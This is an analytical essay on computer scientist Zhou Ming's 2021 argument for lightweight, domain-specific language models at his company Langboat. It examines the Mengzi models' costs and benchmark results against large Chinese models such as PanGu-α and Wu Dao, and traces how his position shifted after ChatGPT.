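# Zhou Ming's argument for small and domain-specific language models

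## Zhou Ming, Langboat and China's first race for larger models

Zhou Ming, a Chinese computer scientist who works on natural language processing (getting computers to handle human language), argued in 2021 that a small language model adapted to one field and one task serves a business better than a very large general-purpose model. He recommended models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while the best-known Chinese models that year had 200 billion or more.

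Zhou called his kind of model lightweight. In an undated slide deck, *孟子轻量化预训练模型* ("The Mengzi lightweight pre-trained models"), he and Zhang Zhuosheng claimed that a model customised for each field and each task surpasses the general large one. The deck cites their October 2021 paper. Zhang was a doctoral student and an intern at Langboat, the Beijing company that Zhou had founded in June 2021 to build such models. Langboat's model family is called Mengzi, the Chinese name of the philosopher Mencius.

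### Zhou's career and his company

Zhou began with machine translation. According to *Ming Zhou*, Langboat's account of his career, he wrote CEMT-I, one of China's earliest Chinese–English translation systems, for his doctorate at the Harbin Institute of Technology, which he received in 1991. The system used grammar rules he had designed himself. While at Tsinghua University, he developed J-Beijing, a Chinese–Japanese translation product that was also rule-based, for the Japanese company Kodensha. In 1999 he joined Microsoft Research Asia and led its language research for two decades. His group moved from rules to statistics and, after 2012, to neural networks, and its work was used in Bing, Office and the chatbot XiaoIce.

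The last of these changes was the move to pre-trained models, which learn from a large body of general text before anyone adapts them to a specific task. *Unified Language Model Pre-training for Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2019) presented UniLM, a single pre-trained model that developers could adapt both to understanding text, such as answering questions about a passage, and to writing it. Zhou is eighth of the paper's nine authors, and Langboat describes him as the model's leader.

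In the same year he was president of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main international society. In his presidential address that July, *The Bright Future of ACL/NLP* (Zhou, 2019), he called pre-training followed by adaptation "a new paradigm" and then complained of the "huge cost of computer power" the field had come to depend on. One slide, on what he called an arms race in computing power, compared a standard translation model, which scored 28.8 on a common measure of translation quality, with one designed by automated search, which scored 29.0. He also went through the mistakes of Chinese–English translation systems. In one sentence, the system had dropped the word "Ecuador", turning that country's embassy in London into the British embassy.

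Zhou announced his departure from Microsoft on 17 December 2020. *Zhou Ming, Assistant Director of Microsoft Research Asia NLP Resigns* (Synced, 2020) reported that he would become chief scientist at the AI institute of Innovation Works, also known as Sinovation Ventures, the venture capital fund of his former colleague Kai-Fu Lee. The fund began incubating his company, Langboat, in January 2021, according to *澜舟科技周明:人工智能技术正在从“感知智能”大步迈向“认知智能”* (Lin, 2021), an article based on an interview with him. Langboat dates its founding to June 2021. Sinovation Ventures led the seed and angel rounds, and a further round of nearly 100 million yuan, led by Lenovo's venture arm and the investment firm Eight Roads, was announced in early 2022. Langboat also lists the Scientists Fund and Zhongguancun Science City as investors.

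Zhou therefore sells the kind of model he recommends. Langboat's customers are businesses, which either subscribe to its software online or run it on their own machines to keep their data in-house. Zhou had a second interest as chief scientist of the fund that backed the company. However, he was already worried about the cost of computing in his 2019 address, when he worked for one of the richest companies in the world, which is some evidence that his opinion did not simply follow from his business. The address does not show that he already preferred small models, since it listed model compression alongside better chips and more powerful cloud computing as remedies.

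### Parameters, pre-training and fine-tuning

A brokerage might use a language model to sort incoming news stories by subject, such as earnings, mergers, regulation or lawsuits. The model's parameters are numbers that determine which label it gives each story, and training adjusts them step by step until the labels are mostly right. A model with more parameters can store more of what it learns, but in an ordinary design it also needs more computing each time someone uses it.

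Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage. *Mengzi* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the paper on Langboat's first models, with Zhou as last author, describes pre-training the base model on 300 gigabytes of Chinese text from Wikipedia, news and web pages. The procedure hid 15 per cent of the words, had the model predict them from the surrounding words, and slightly adjusted the model's 103 million parameters after each error. Pre-training can use so much text because nobody has to label it. By the end, the model has learned a good deal about which Chinese words go together, but it cannot yet sort news articles.

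Fine-tuning adds that ability. Staff at the brokerage label past stories by hand, engineers attach a small output layer with one slot for each subject, and further training on the labelled stories adjusts the parameters until the correct slot scores highest. Labelling is the expensive part for the customer. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, write that fine-tuning usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, and each new task requires a new set.

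A domain-specific model goes through one more round of training in between. Zhang and colleagues continued pre-training their base model on 20 gigabytes of financial news, company announcements and analysts' reports. The resulting model is no larger, but its training data included far more of the language used in profit warnings and share placements. Zhang and colleagues list classifying financial news among its uses.

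A general model is meant to work without separate training for each field and task. Brown and colleagues at the American company OpenAI built GPT-3 for this purpose. To sort news with it, the brokerage would write an instruction, add perhaps 10 to 100 stories with their correct labels, and end with the new story. The model continues the pattern, and none of its parameters change. Researchers call this few-shot learning. It avoids nearly all the labelling, but the model has to process each story with 175 billion parameters, about 1,700 times as many as in the Mengzi model.

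Zhou's claim combines size and specialisation, which are separate choices. A company could train a very large model further on financial text, or use a small model with no financial training. If a small finance model beats a large general one, that result alone does not show how much of the advantage came from the financial text, how much came from fine-tuning, or whether a larger model with the same training would have done even better.

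### The announcements of 2020 and 2021

Before GPT-3, language models had grown from 100 million parameters to 17 billion in about two years, according to Brown and colleagues. Their own model, GPT-3, had 175 billion, ten times as many as the largest earlier "dense" model, a type that uses every parameter in every calculation.

GPT-3 had a considerable effect on Chinese researchers. According to *中国大模型简史01*, TMTPost's September 2026 history of China's large models, the Tsinghua researcher Liu Zhiyuan and his team had been working with two or three graphics processors and had thought they were not far behind the international frontier. GPT-3 moved that frontier to another order of magnitude in scale. Liu asked the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute supported by the city government, for more machines and got them within days. In October 2020 the academy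 started a large-model project called Wu Dao.

In April 2021, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) presented Huawei's Chinese model in *PanGu-α*. It had up to 200 billion parameters (207.0 billion in their table of configurations) and was, to their knowledge, the largest in the language. They wrote that access to GPT-3 was limited and that it had been trained mostly on English, and they offered their model as a way to advance public research on Chinese. They trained it on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend processors, while Langboat used 32 graphics cards for its base model. The team built PanGu-α in three sizes, and their few-shot tests across a wide range of language tasks covered the versions with 2.6 and 13 billion parameters, but not the largest.

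PanGu-α may not be the same Pangu that Huawei Cloud showed at its developer conference on 25 April. TMTPost reports that the Huawei Cloud model had parameters in the hundred-billion range and 40 terabytes of training text, whereas Zeng and colleagues report 1.1 terabytes after cleaning for PanGu-α. The figure of 200 billion parameters is reliable only for PanGu-α.

Five weeks later, on 1 June 2021, BAAI presented Wu Dao 2.0. Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI* gives its size as 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times GPT-3's, and names the Tsinghua professor Jie Tang as leader of a team of more than a hundred researchers. A scholarly survey, *Evolution of Natural Language Processing Technology* (2023), gives the same figure and adds that details of the training data are unknown. BAAI itself compared Wu Dao 2.0 with Google's Switch Transformer. *Beijing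 AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (Global Times, 2021) reported that Wu Dao had broken the Google model's record of 1.6 trillion parameters.

Wu Dao 2.0's parameter count, ten times GPT-3's, can't be compared directly with that of a dense model like GPT-3 or PanGu-α. Wu Dao 2.0 was a mixture of experts, a design that divides much of the model into parts and sends each input through only a few of them, so most of its parameters are idle at any given moment. According to TMTPost, Tang called Wu Dao a child at the launch and said its intelligence still fell short of what the team hoped for.

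In December, the search company Baidu introduced ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a 260-billion-parameter model it had developed with Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen.

### Why size became the headline figure

Part of the reason was a scientific result. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that a model's loss, the penalty for poor predictions of the next piece of text, falls along a smooth curve (a power law) as parameters, training text and computing increase. Details such as the network's depth or width mattered little by comparison. A laboratory could therefore estimate a larger model's loss before training it.

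They also worked out how to divide a computing budget between model size and training text, and their answer favoured a larger model over more text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) restates the result as N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27, where C is the computing budget, N is the best number of parameters and D is the best amount of text. With ten times the computing, then, a laboratory should build a model about 5.4 times as large and train it on about 1.9 times as much text. The gains shrink as models grow, and each doubling of the model lowers the loss by only a few per cent.

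GPT-3 made the gains from scale visible to people outside the field, who have little interest in a lower loss. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reproduced a chart showing that its average accuracy on 42 tests rose with the number of parameters, and rose fastest when the model was given a few examples. GPT-2, its predecessor with 1.5 billion parameters, had a similar design but had shown little of this ability. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) records that participants in an expert workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that such abilities had come merely from scaling up the model and its data. Several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3.

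Parameter counts were also convenient because, unlike test scores, they could be compared across Chinese and English. Anyone could set Wu Dao's 1.75 trillion parameters beside GPT-3's 175 billion. A large count also proved that an institution had the machines and engineers to train such a model. Du (2021), in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI*, reported the Wu Dao launch as a contest to train the most parameters, and remarked that senior people at the academy, at least, believed there was a race.

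Large models appealed to businesses for a different reason, and both camps started from much the same complaint about how AI was built. Tian Qi, who introduced Pangu for Huawei Cloud, compared the existing approach to a craft workshop, in which engineers collect and label data and train a model for one customer, then start again for the next. He wanted one large model to take over most of that work. Zhou and Zhang also described fragmentation, and wrote that pre-training followed by fine-tuning had ended it. In their version, the shared base model is small and the customer still pays for some adaptation.

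GPT-3's own results were compatible with that position. Brown and colleagues reported that few-shot learning had so far generally done much worse than the best fine-tuned models, though GPT-3 matched them on some tests and beat them on a few. It struggled with some reading-comprehension sets and with judging whether one sentence follows from another. A brokerage with one fixed task and plenty of labelled stories had no obvious reason to give up fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues left fine-tuning GPT-3 to future work, so they could not say what such a firm would have gained by fine-tuning a model of that size.

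## The argument of 2021 and the Mengzi models that tested it

At a seminar on large models, Zhou and Zhang argued that training had become far more expensive because models had been growing much faster than hardware was improving. They added that giant models adapt poorly to particular tasks, are expensive to deploy and use too much energy. They proposed small customised models instead, which they claimed would also perform better.

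In the Mengzi paper, Zhang and colleagues set the easier goal of outperforming other models of the same size. A model could meet that goal and still do far worse than a much larger one. The paper also reports that Mengzi beat a much larger model, but with a different version from the one the company released.

### What training and adaptation cost

Zhou and Zhang collected the prices below from public sources. The last column is a simple division of their figures.

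| Model | Year | Parameters (billions) | Training cost | Cost per billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2018 | 0.34 | $12,000 | $35,000 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 0.34 | $61,000 | $179,000 |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 | $184,320 | $123,000 |
| T5 | 2019 | 11 | $1,300,000 | $118,000 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 | $4,600,000 | $26,000 |

By Zhou and Zhang's figures, GPT-3 has about 515 times as many parameters as BERT and cost about 383 times as much to train. Size and cost therefore rose almost together, although Zhou and Zhang described the growth as three orders of magnitude in size and two in cost. They also list the amount of data and the power of the processors as factors in cost, and XLNet cost five times as much as BERT with the same number of parameters. Their basic point still holds that $4.6 million is a great deal to spend on a model for sorting documents.

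These are prices for pre-training, though, and a developer pays them once. A bank that downloads an open model or rents a commercial one doesn't pay for pre-training directly. It pays to adapt the model and then to run it, so the more relevant figures are the ones Zhou and Zhang gave for adaptation. With eight Nvidia 3090 graphics cards, they said, moving the base model to a new field takes about three days and adapting it to a task takes half a day. In GPU-hours (one card working for one hour), that is:

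- new field: 8 cards × 72 hours = 576 GPU-hours
- new task: 8 cards × 12 hours = 96 GPU-hours

The first task in a new field therefore takes 672 GPU-hours and each later one takes 96, so a company with ten tasks in one field would need 1,536 GPU-hours, a modest amount of computing. This total excludes labelling and the original pre-training. Zhang and colleagues report that the pre-training ran for a million steps, but not how many days it took.

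The argument about deployment is easier to check. If each parameter takes two bytes of memory, the 103-million-parameter Mengzi model fills about 0.2 gigabytes and runs comfortably on one card. A model with 200 billion parameters fills 400 gigabytes, so a customer would need at least 17 cards with 24 gigabytes each to hold it. Memory was still a problem in July 2022, when AMiner's *GLM-130B* presented it as an advantage that its 130-billion-parameter Chinese–English model could run on a single server with eight 40-gigabyte cards.

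### How Mengzi gets more from the same size

Zhang and colleagues rejected the well-known ways of improving a small model as impractical. Distillation requires training a large teacher model first, which uses much of the computing that a small model is supposed to save. Compression methods, such as removing parts of a trained model, often change its structure so much that it no longer works with standard software.

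Mengzi keeps the structure of RoBERTa, a widely used improved version of BERT, so a company that already runs a model of this type can switch to Mengzi by replacing only the parameter file. All the improvement therefore had to come from training, and the team wanted only additions that it could drop afterward.

Most of the training is masked-word prediction. For example, the model might be given the sentence "The company expects its first-quarter profit to fall" with the word "profit" hidden. It assigns a probability to each of the 21,128 entries in its vocabulary. If the correct entry gets a probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. To save computing, the team used passages of up to 128 tokens (in Chinese, a token is usually one character) for the first nine-tenths of the training and up to 512 for the rest.

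The second ingredient is grammar. A free program called spaCy goes through the text and labels each word's part of speech and any names of people, places or organisations. Mengzi has to predict these labels as well as the hidden words, and the team adds up the penalties:

L = L(hidden words) + L(parts of speech) + L(names)

Langboat explained the reason for this in its technical description of the models. Research had found that pre-trained models were still underfitting, meaning that they had not learned all they could from their training text, and explicit human knowledge of language might help. spaCy produces the labels without human work, but it makes mistakes, which Mengzi also learns. It is also unclear whether every released model was trained with all the labels. The documentation for the finance model, Langboat's *Mengzi-BERT base fin model (Chinese)*, lists parts of speech among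 the training tasks but not names.

In the next exercise, sentence order, the model receives two neighbouring pieces of text, sometimes swapped, and decides whether they are in the right order. Zhou and Zhang found that this helped. An older exercise, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows another at all, made no obvious difference.

The last method corrects the training signal. Hiding words damages some sentences more than others, so some examples are much harder. The model may also fill a gap with a suitable word that isn't the original, such as "shares dropped" where the text had "shares fell", and ordinary training treats this as an error. Zhou and Zhang's method estimates how much the masking has damaged the sentence and how close the model's version is to the original in meaning, and uses both estimates to calculate the penalty. They reported better results on later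 tasks and more resistance to attacks that swap in synonyms. Zhang and colleagues promised the details in a later version of the paper, so readers could not reproduce this step from the published description.

Zhang and colleagues also did not test the effect of leaving out any one of these methods. They compared the finished model with a Chinese RoBERTa that another team had trained on its own text, so any advantage could come from the grammar labels, the sentence-order task, the correction or the training text.

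In 2022 Langboat took up retrieval, another way of keeping models small. A search program finds passages similar to the user's input and passes them to the model, which no longer has to hold every fact in its parameters. An unsigned article Langboat published in March 2022 called the combination of lightweight models and retrieval "an inevitable trend" and recommended retrieval to companies and laboratories with little computing power. The article also warned that the additional search slows the model down and that the results depend heavily on finding similar text. On its product page, Langboat says one advantage is that the knowledge stored outside the model can change in real time.

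Langboat released a small model of this kind that autumn, *ReGPT-125M-200G* (2022). It is an English model built on GPT-Neo, an existing model with 125 million parameters, and its documentation gives no test results. Better evidence comes from *Retro*, the retrieval model from the British laboratory DeepMind that had prompted Langboat's interest. *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023) found that Retro largely outperformed an ordinary GPT model on tasks that depend on factual knowledge and was about equal on others. Retro's gain was roughly constant from 150 million to 7 billion parameters, so retrieval helps small models but doesn't close the gap with larger models that also use it.

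### The CLUE results

Zhang and colleagues tested Mengzi on nine tasks from CLUE, the Chinese language-understanding benchmark. In one task, the model judges whether two questions from customers of a consumer-loan service mean the same thing. In an example from Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "clue"*, one customer asks whether the number of repayments can be changed and another asks the same about the method of repayment. The correct answer is that these are different questions. The other tasks also have fixed answers, and the model picks a category, chooses from a list or marks the words in a passage that answer a question.

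| Task | RoBERTa (108 million) | Mengzi (103 million) | Pangu | Larger Mengzi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching customer questions (AFQMC) | 74.30 | 74.58 | 78.11 | 81.79 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (CMNLI) | 80.70 | 82.12 | 85.19 | 86.13 |
| Keywords of scientific papers (CSL) | 80.67 | 85.40 | 87.73 | 89.87 |
| Sorting news headlines (TNEWS) | 57.51 | 57.97 | 72.07 | 75.06 |
| Sorting long texts (IFLYTEK) | 60.80 | 60.68 | 65.19 | 65.08 |
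| What a pronoun refers to (WSC) | 67.20 | 87.50 | 95.52 | 96.55 |
| Finding answers in a passage (CMRC 2018) | 77.59 | 78.54 | 84.45 | 83.95 |
| Filling in idioms (CHID) | 83.78 | 84.16 | 93.25 | 96.00 |
| Multiple-choice reading (C3) | 67.06 | 71.70 | 85.64 | 92.39 |

The scores for the two small models come from CLUE's development data, which researchers can use while developing a model, and the scores in the other two columns come from the official test data. Scores can be compared only within each pair.

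The small Mengzi beat RoBERTa on eight of the nine subtasks and lost narrowly on classifying long texts, 60.68 to 60.80, although Zhang and colleagues claimed "consistent improvements on all the subtasks". Its average advantage was 3.7 points, but more than half of that came from the pronoun task, where it gained 20.3 points. Without that task, the average advantage was 1.6 points. This is a decent result for a model the same size as RoBERTa, and a company could get it just by replacing a file.

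Zhou and Zhang showed a leaderboard on which the larger Mengzi had scored 84.26 in July 2021, ahead of Huawei's Pangu at 83.05 and not far below the human score of 85.61. CLUE still listed the models' entries as awaiting certification. Mengzi beat Pangu on seven of the nine tasks in the table and lost on sorting long texts and on finding answers in a passage.

Pangu was at least a hundred times as large as the entry from Zhang and colleagues, who list Pangu at 200 billion parameters and their own model at about 1 billion. Both figures are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues also write that their entry follows RoBERTa's "large" setting, and a standard model of that kind, with 24 layers and a width of 1,024, has only about 0.32 billion parameters. "About 1 billion" is therefore best read as an order of magnitude, and the real model may have been smaller. Huawei Cloud's *Pangu Large Models* describes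 the company's Pangu language model as having 100 billion parameters.

The rest of the leaderboard is weaker evidence for small models. The next entry, Motian, came from the team behind Tencent's QQ Browser and scored 84.06, 0.2 points less than Mengzi. Zhou and Zhang class it among models with tens of billions of parameters, while Zhang and colleagues list it at about 1 billion. If Zhang and colleagues are right, Mengzi's closest competitor was another small model. Their paper also includes a later entry, ShenZhou, which has about 10 billion parameters and beat Mengzi on four of the nine tasks.

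The larger Mengzi also had help that an ordinary customer's model would not have. Zhang and colleagues used distillation, the method they had criticised a few pages earlier. They trained a teacher model and then fine-tuned Mengzi to solve the task while keeping its internal states close to the teacher's. They also added training data. For finding answers in a passage, they used a second Chinese dataset and a translated English one, and for idioms they searched their own text collection for sentences containing each idiom in the dictionary.

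These additions made a considerable difference on the development data. On finding answers in a passage, distillation raised the score from 81.4 to 82.6, and extra data raised it to 85.3. On multiple-choice reading, distillation alone added 1.9 points. On idioms, extra data and two changes to the fine-tuning procedure added 2.8. Mengzi's overall lead over Pangu was 1.2 points, so it could easily have depended on these methods. (Huawei may have used similar ones. Zhang and colleagues describe all the leaderboard entries as large models "with enhancements".)

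Zhang and colleagues wrote that the methods were mainly for competing on the leaderboard. Their use of distillation is therefore less inconsistent than it first looks, because they had rejected it for real-world applications, not for competitions. But this also makes the leaderboard score poor evidence of what a customer would get from half a day on eight graphics cards. Langboat also used distillation in its products. In the same slides, Zhou and Zhang show that the company's translation engine improved from 46.10 to 48.43 on a standard measure of translation quality after they added a large model with distillation and other methods. Competing engines scored 45.97 and 44.79, so most of Langboat's lead came from this step.

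### What financial text added

The other half of Zhou's argument is that a model should specialise in a field, which a leaderboard of general Chinese tasks cannot test. Zhou told Lin that Langboat had finished lightweight models for finance and marketing in September 2021, and Zhang and colleagues tested the finance model on four tasks. The models in the last two columns below differ only in the finance model's extra training on financial text, so the gap between their scores shows the effect of that training.

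| Financial task | RoBERTa | Mengzi | Mengzi with financial text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found in the first 10 results | 90.20 | 90.40 | 91.00 |
| Relevant documents found in the first 20 results | 92.90 | 92.40 | 93.50 |
| Recognising names and events | 88.11 | 88.51 | 88.53 |
| Extracting relations | 77.44 | 77.51 | 77.57 |
| Linking names to the right entity | 93.40 | 93.80 | 94.10 |

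The financial text helped a little with search and hardly at all with the other tasks. Gains of 0.02 and 0.06 points are so small that repeating the fine-tuning might well reverse them, and Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs. They also used their own datasets for every task except recognising names and events, so outsiders could not easily check the results. Langboat's technical explanation called the finance model's advantage over RoBERTa a "significant performance improvement", although none of its gains reached a full point.

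On these figures, a customer who skipped the 576 GPU-hours of training on financial text and only fine-tuned the general Mengzi would have lost very little performance. One possible reason is that the models had already learned most of what the tasks required from fine-tuning. Every model in the table was fine-tuned on labelled financial examples before the test, and the general Mengzi's pre-training had included plenty of news. Training on financial text might help more when a customer has very few labelled examples, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this. They also did not test a large general model on the same financial tasks, which was the most important comparison for checking Zhou's claim.

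### Why the results stop at fine-tuned tasks

Zhou's case for small models was good for fixed tasks with plenty of labelled examples. The leaderboard showed that a model of around a billion parameters or fewer could match one at least a hundred times as large if it was fine-tuned carefully enough. It did not show that specialised models beat general ones, because the developers of both the small and the large models were competing on the same tasks, using whatever improvements they could find.

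CLUE could not test open-ended writing. Its tasks only require a model to choose labels and mark passages, and the Mengzi models on its leaderboard were not designed to write text. Langboat had a separate model for writing, with 220 million parameters. Zhou and Zhang compared a version of it with a model they called "GPT", whose size they did not give. Each model had to write marketing copy from a title, some keywords and a few facts. Mengzi scored 86.0 to GPT's 56.0 on whether the copy reflected this information, and the two scored similarly on most other measures.

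That is a useful result for an advertising agency, since copy that ignores the facts about a product is worthless. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a shampoo advertisement that mentioned women's hair loss instead of men's. However, Langboat had trained its model for this kind of writing, and the test did little to measure whether it could answer an unfamiliar question or follow a new instruction. The automatic measures were also crude, since human-written texts scored worse on fluency than every model's.

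The results also could not show what happens without fine-tuning. The small Mengzi's answers are close to guesses until someone trains its output layer for a task, while large general models were supposed to work without that step. HyperAI's *Language Modelling On Clue Cmnli* lists later scores for two of these large models on judging whether one sentence follows from another, 77.0 for GLM-130B and 51.7 for Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan. The fine-tuned small Mengzi had scored 82.12, though possibly on different data. A customer with labelled examples would still have preferred Mengzi in 2022, but one without them could use GLM-130B and get within about five points of that score.

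Langboat began working on this problem itself. Langboat's *Open-Sourced Models* describes a version of its 220-million-parameter writing model that the company trained on 27 datasets at once, with 301 differently worded instructions, so that a user could switch tasks by changing the instruction. According to a copy of the model's documentation, Proginn's *孟子T5预训练生成模型-中文-base-多任务* (2024) ("Mengzi T5 pre-trained generation model, Chinese, base, multi-task"), the model ranked first in August 2022 on versions of CLUE that provide few or no labelled examples. It was still lightweight by Zhou's definition, but no longer customised for each task.

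## What changed in his position after ChatGPT

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Zhou still advised Chinese start-ups not to compete on model size. But he now considered several tens of millions of yuan a reasonable price for a model, and he no longer recommended a specific parameter count. His own company later advertised models of up to 100 billion parameters. His only known dated first-hand statements from these years are two from March 2023 and one from March 2024, so his views in 2025 and 2026 are unknown.

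### Two statements in March 2023

On 15 March 2023 Langboat signed a cooperation agreement with AInnovation, a listed company that sells AI systems to manufacturers and financial firms. Sinovation Ventures published remarks from the signing by Kai-Fu Lee, who chaired both AInnovation and the fund behind Langboat. Lee said that earlier AI had needed many models, each limited to one field, but that a single "foundation model" with knowledge of many fields could now do all kinds of tasks.

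This was nearly the opposite of Zhou's slides, which had recommended a separate model for each field and each task. Zhou took a position somewhere in between, saying the two companies would build "ChatGPT-like large models" for manufacturing and other industries. He still wanted models for particular industries, but a ChatGPT-like model handles many tasks, and he did not call these models lightweight.

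Lee was starting a company to build a general model, and Tencent, Alibaba and a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan had similar plans. In his second statement, quoted in *ChatGPT fever sparks plans for better alternatives in China* (Cheng, 2023), Zhou said start-ups that wanted to follow them had to consider the cost of graphics processors and staff, and that it did not suit them to "chase large models and burn money". They could better afford to train a model for several tens of millions of yuan and then offer customers personalised services. He did not recommend trying to surpass OpenAI across the board "for now", and told them to find a niche and proceed step by step.

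In slides from 2021, Zhou and Zhang illustrated how expensive giant models were with the cost of training GPT-3, which they put at $4.6 million, or about 32 million yuan at the exchange rate of March 2023. Two years later Zhou was recommending a similar budget, several tens of millions of yuan, to start-ups. The two figures may not cover the same things, because the GPT-3 figure was for training alone and Zhou may have included wages in his. He gave no model size, but at GPT-3's cost per parameter the money would have paid for a model about as large as GPT-3.

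The advice also suited Langboat's situation. Langboat could not outspend Tencent or Alibaba, and building a general model would have put it in competition with its own backer's new company. The Information, an American technology publication, nevertheless singled out Langboat for its funding and its founder's experience in *Five Startups Vying to Be the OpenAI of China*.

### Cost and the nine-character rule

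A year later, Langboat held a press conference to announce a partnership with 01.AI, the model company Lee had founded. Sina Technology (2024) reported on 20 March that Zhou expected 2024 to be the year industries put large models to practical use. A well-known Chinese internet slogan uses seven characters to stand for focus, perfection, word of mouth and speed. Zhou added the two characters for "cost" and called the result the nine-character rule for deploying large models.

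He also listed four problems that anyone selling large models to businesses had to solve:

- the cost of training and deployment
- how well the model fits the customer's industry
- hallucination, meaning that a model states things that are false
- data security

The first two items on Zhou's list come directly from the 2021 argument. Hallucination was less of a concern then, because most of the tasks on which Langboat tested Mengzi had a fixed set of answers. A model that summarizes a news story can invent a merger, while a model that sorts stories can only choose the wrong label. The addition of hallucination to the list therefore reflects a change in the product as well as in Zhou's thinking.

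On-premises deployment, which keeps customers' data on their own machines, is one way to address data security. Sina Technology reports that Zhou explained Langboat's work on all four problems, but not that he recommended small models as the solution to either hallucination or data security.

### Which claims he kept

| Zhou's position in 2021 | His statements in 2023 and 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|
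| Giant models cost too much to train and deploy | Start-ups should not "burn money" on them, and cost belongs in the rule for deployment | Kept |
| A model should suit the customer's field | Start-ups should find a niche, and models must fit the industry | Kept |
| Each field and each task should have its own model | Langboat and AInnovation would build ChatGPT-like models for industries | Revised |
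| A model should have 100 million to 1 billion parameters | A start-up should spend several tens of millions of yuan, with no size given | Revised |
| Small customised models perform better than large general ones | No statement | Not repeated |
| Giant models use too much energy | No statement | Not repeated |

The most important change is that Zhou no longer claimed that small models performed better. In 2021 he argued that a small customised model was both cheaper and better, so even a rich company had a reason to choose one. In 2023 he argued from what a start-up could afford. That argument is weaker, and it doesn't apply to Tencent or to a bank that can rent a large model.

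Zhou had probably narrowed his claim to particular fields, where he still expected smaller companies to compete. His advice not to try to surpass OpenAI across the board would be odd from someone who thought small models were generally better. However, the newspaper quoted only a few sentences from a press conference about a partnership, not a technical seminar, which is too little evidence to conclude that he had abandoned the stronger claim.

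### Langboat's larger models

Langboat released its first chat model, Mengzi GPT V1 (also called mChat), in the same month as Zhou's warning about burning money. That June, its chief technology officer, Zeng Yijie, helped launch an industry alliance with the security company 360, Zhipu AI, Huawei Cloud and others. Langboat (2023) reported that the alliance planned to provide GPT services to a million customers.

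The company also went back to competing on general tests. Langboat's *Mengzi GPT*, an undated product page, reproduces the August 2023 leaderboard of C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions on many subjects:

| Model | Average | Hard questions | Science and engineering | Social science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mengzi | 71.5 | 48.8 | 62.3 | 87.2 |
| ChatGLM2 | 71.1 | 50.0 | 64.4 | 81.6 |
| InternLM-123B | 68.8 | 50.0 | 63.5 | 81.4 |
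| GPT-4 | 68.7 | 54.9 | 67.1 | 77.6 |
| AiLMe-100B v2 | 67.7 | 55.3 | 65.4 | 72.3 |

Mengzi had the highest average score of the five models but the lowest scores on the hard questions and in science and engineering. Its lead over GPT-4 came largely from social science and the humanities, and it trailed GPT-4 by six points on the hard questions. The table doesn't give Mengzi's size, so the result isn't evidence for or against small models. It shows that Langboat was competing across all subjects, although Zhou had advised start-ups to look for a niche.

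The same page describes Mengzi models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters. The largest is a hundred times the upper limit of Zhou's 2021 range and belongs to the class of models he had argued against in his slides. The page must date from December 2023 or later, because it mentions that Langboat had registered Mengzi GPT with China's internet regulator by the end of 2023, and the registration code ends in the date 5 December 2023.

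Langboat also writes that it trained the models on tens of trillions of tokens. A common estimate of the computing needed for training is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

This gives 6 × 10²⁴ operations for 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, needed about 3.15 × 10²³, so training the largest Mengzi on 10 trillion tokens would have taken about 19 times as much computing. That seems unlikely to fit within a budget of several tens of millions of yuan. Langboat may have spent much more than Zhou recommended or trained the largest model on only part of the text.

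In January 2024 Langboat opened the second version of Mengzi GPT to the public in four editions, which Sina Technology lists as standard, lightweight, finance and code. Being lightweight had been the principle behind the whole Mengzi family, but now only one edition was labeled that way. Zhou had originally argued for models that were both small and domain-specific, whereas customers now chose between the lightweight model and the finance model.

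### What "lightweight" came to mean

At the end of March 2024, Langboat released Mengzi3-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model that anyone could download. According to Langboat's documentation, *Mengzi3-13B-Base*, the model uses the architecture of Llama, Meta's open model, and comes from "continued training" on text in several languages. The phrase suggests that Langboat started from an existing model, which would have been far cheaper than training one from scratch and consistent with Zhou's advice on costs.

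An 8-billion-parameter model followed soon after. Langboat's *Mengzi3-8B-Base* describes it as "another lightweight large model" that is free for commercial use and meant for writing, coding, summarising and reading. The word "another" implies that Langboat also considered the 13-billion-parameter model lightweight. Langboat last updated the base version in June 2024 and the chat version that September.

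The first Mengzi model had 103 million parameters, so the two "lightweight" models of 2024 were 78 and 126 times as large. This somewhat overstates the change, because Zhou's 2021 definition of lightweight allowed up to 1 billion parameters, and the new models were 8 and 13 times that limit. It was also the company that used the word this way, and there is no dated statement in which Zhou himself calls an 8-billion-parameter model lightweight.

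The word still fits in a practical sense. At two bytes per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a single 24-gigabyte graphics card, the kind Zhou and Zhang had used for their estimates. The 13-billion model needs 26 gigabytes, slightly too much for that card unless an engineer stores the parameters less precisely. A 100-billion model would need at least nine such cards. A company wanting to keep its data on its own machines could therefore run the 8-billion model about as easily as it had run the old one, though each word would take far more computing.

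The low 2021 estimates for customising a model do not apply to the models Langboat called lightweight in 2024. In 2021 Zhou and Zhang estimated that eight cards could adapt the base model to a new field in three days. If the work grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the same cards would need about 230 days to train an 8-billion-parameter model on the same text. Newer cards or methods that adjust only a small part of the model would shorten this. The larger model may also need less adaptation, because it can follow instructions for many tasks.

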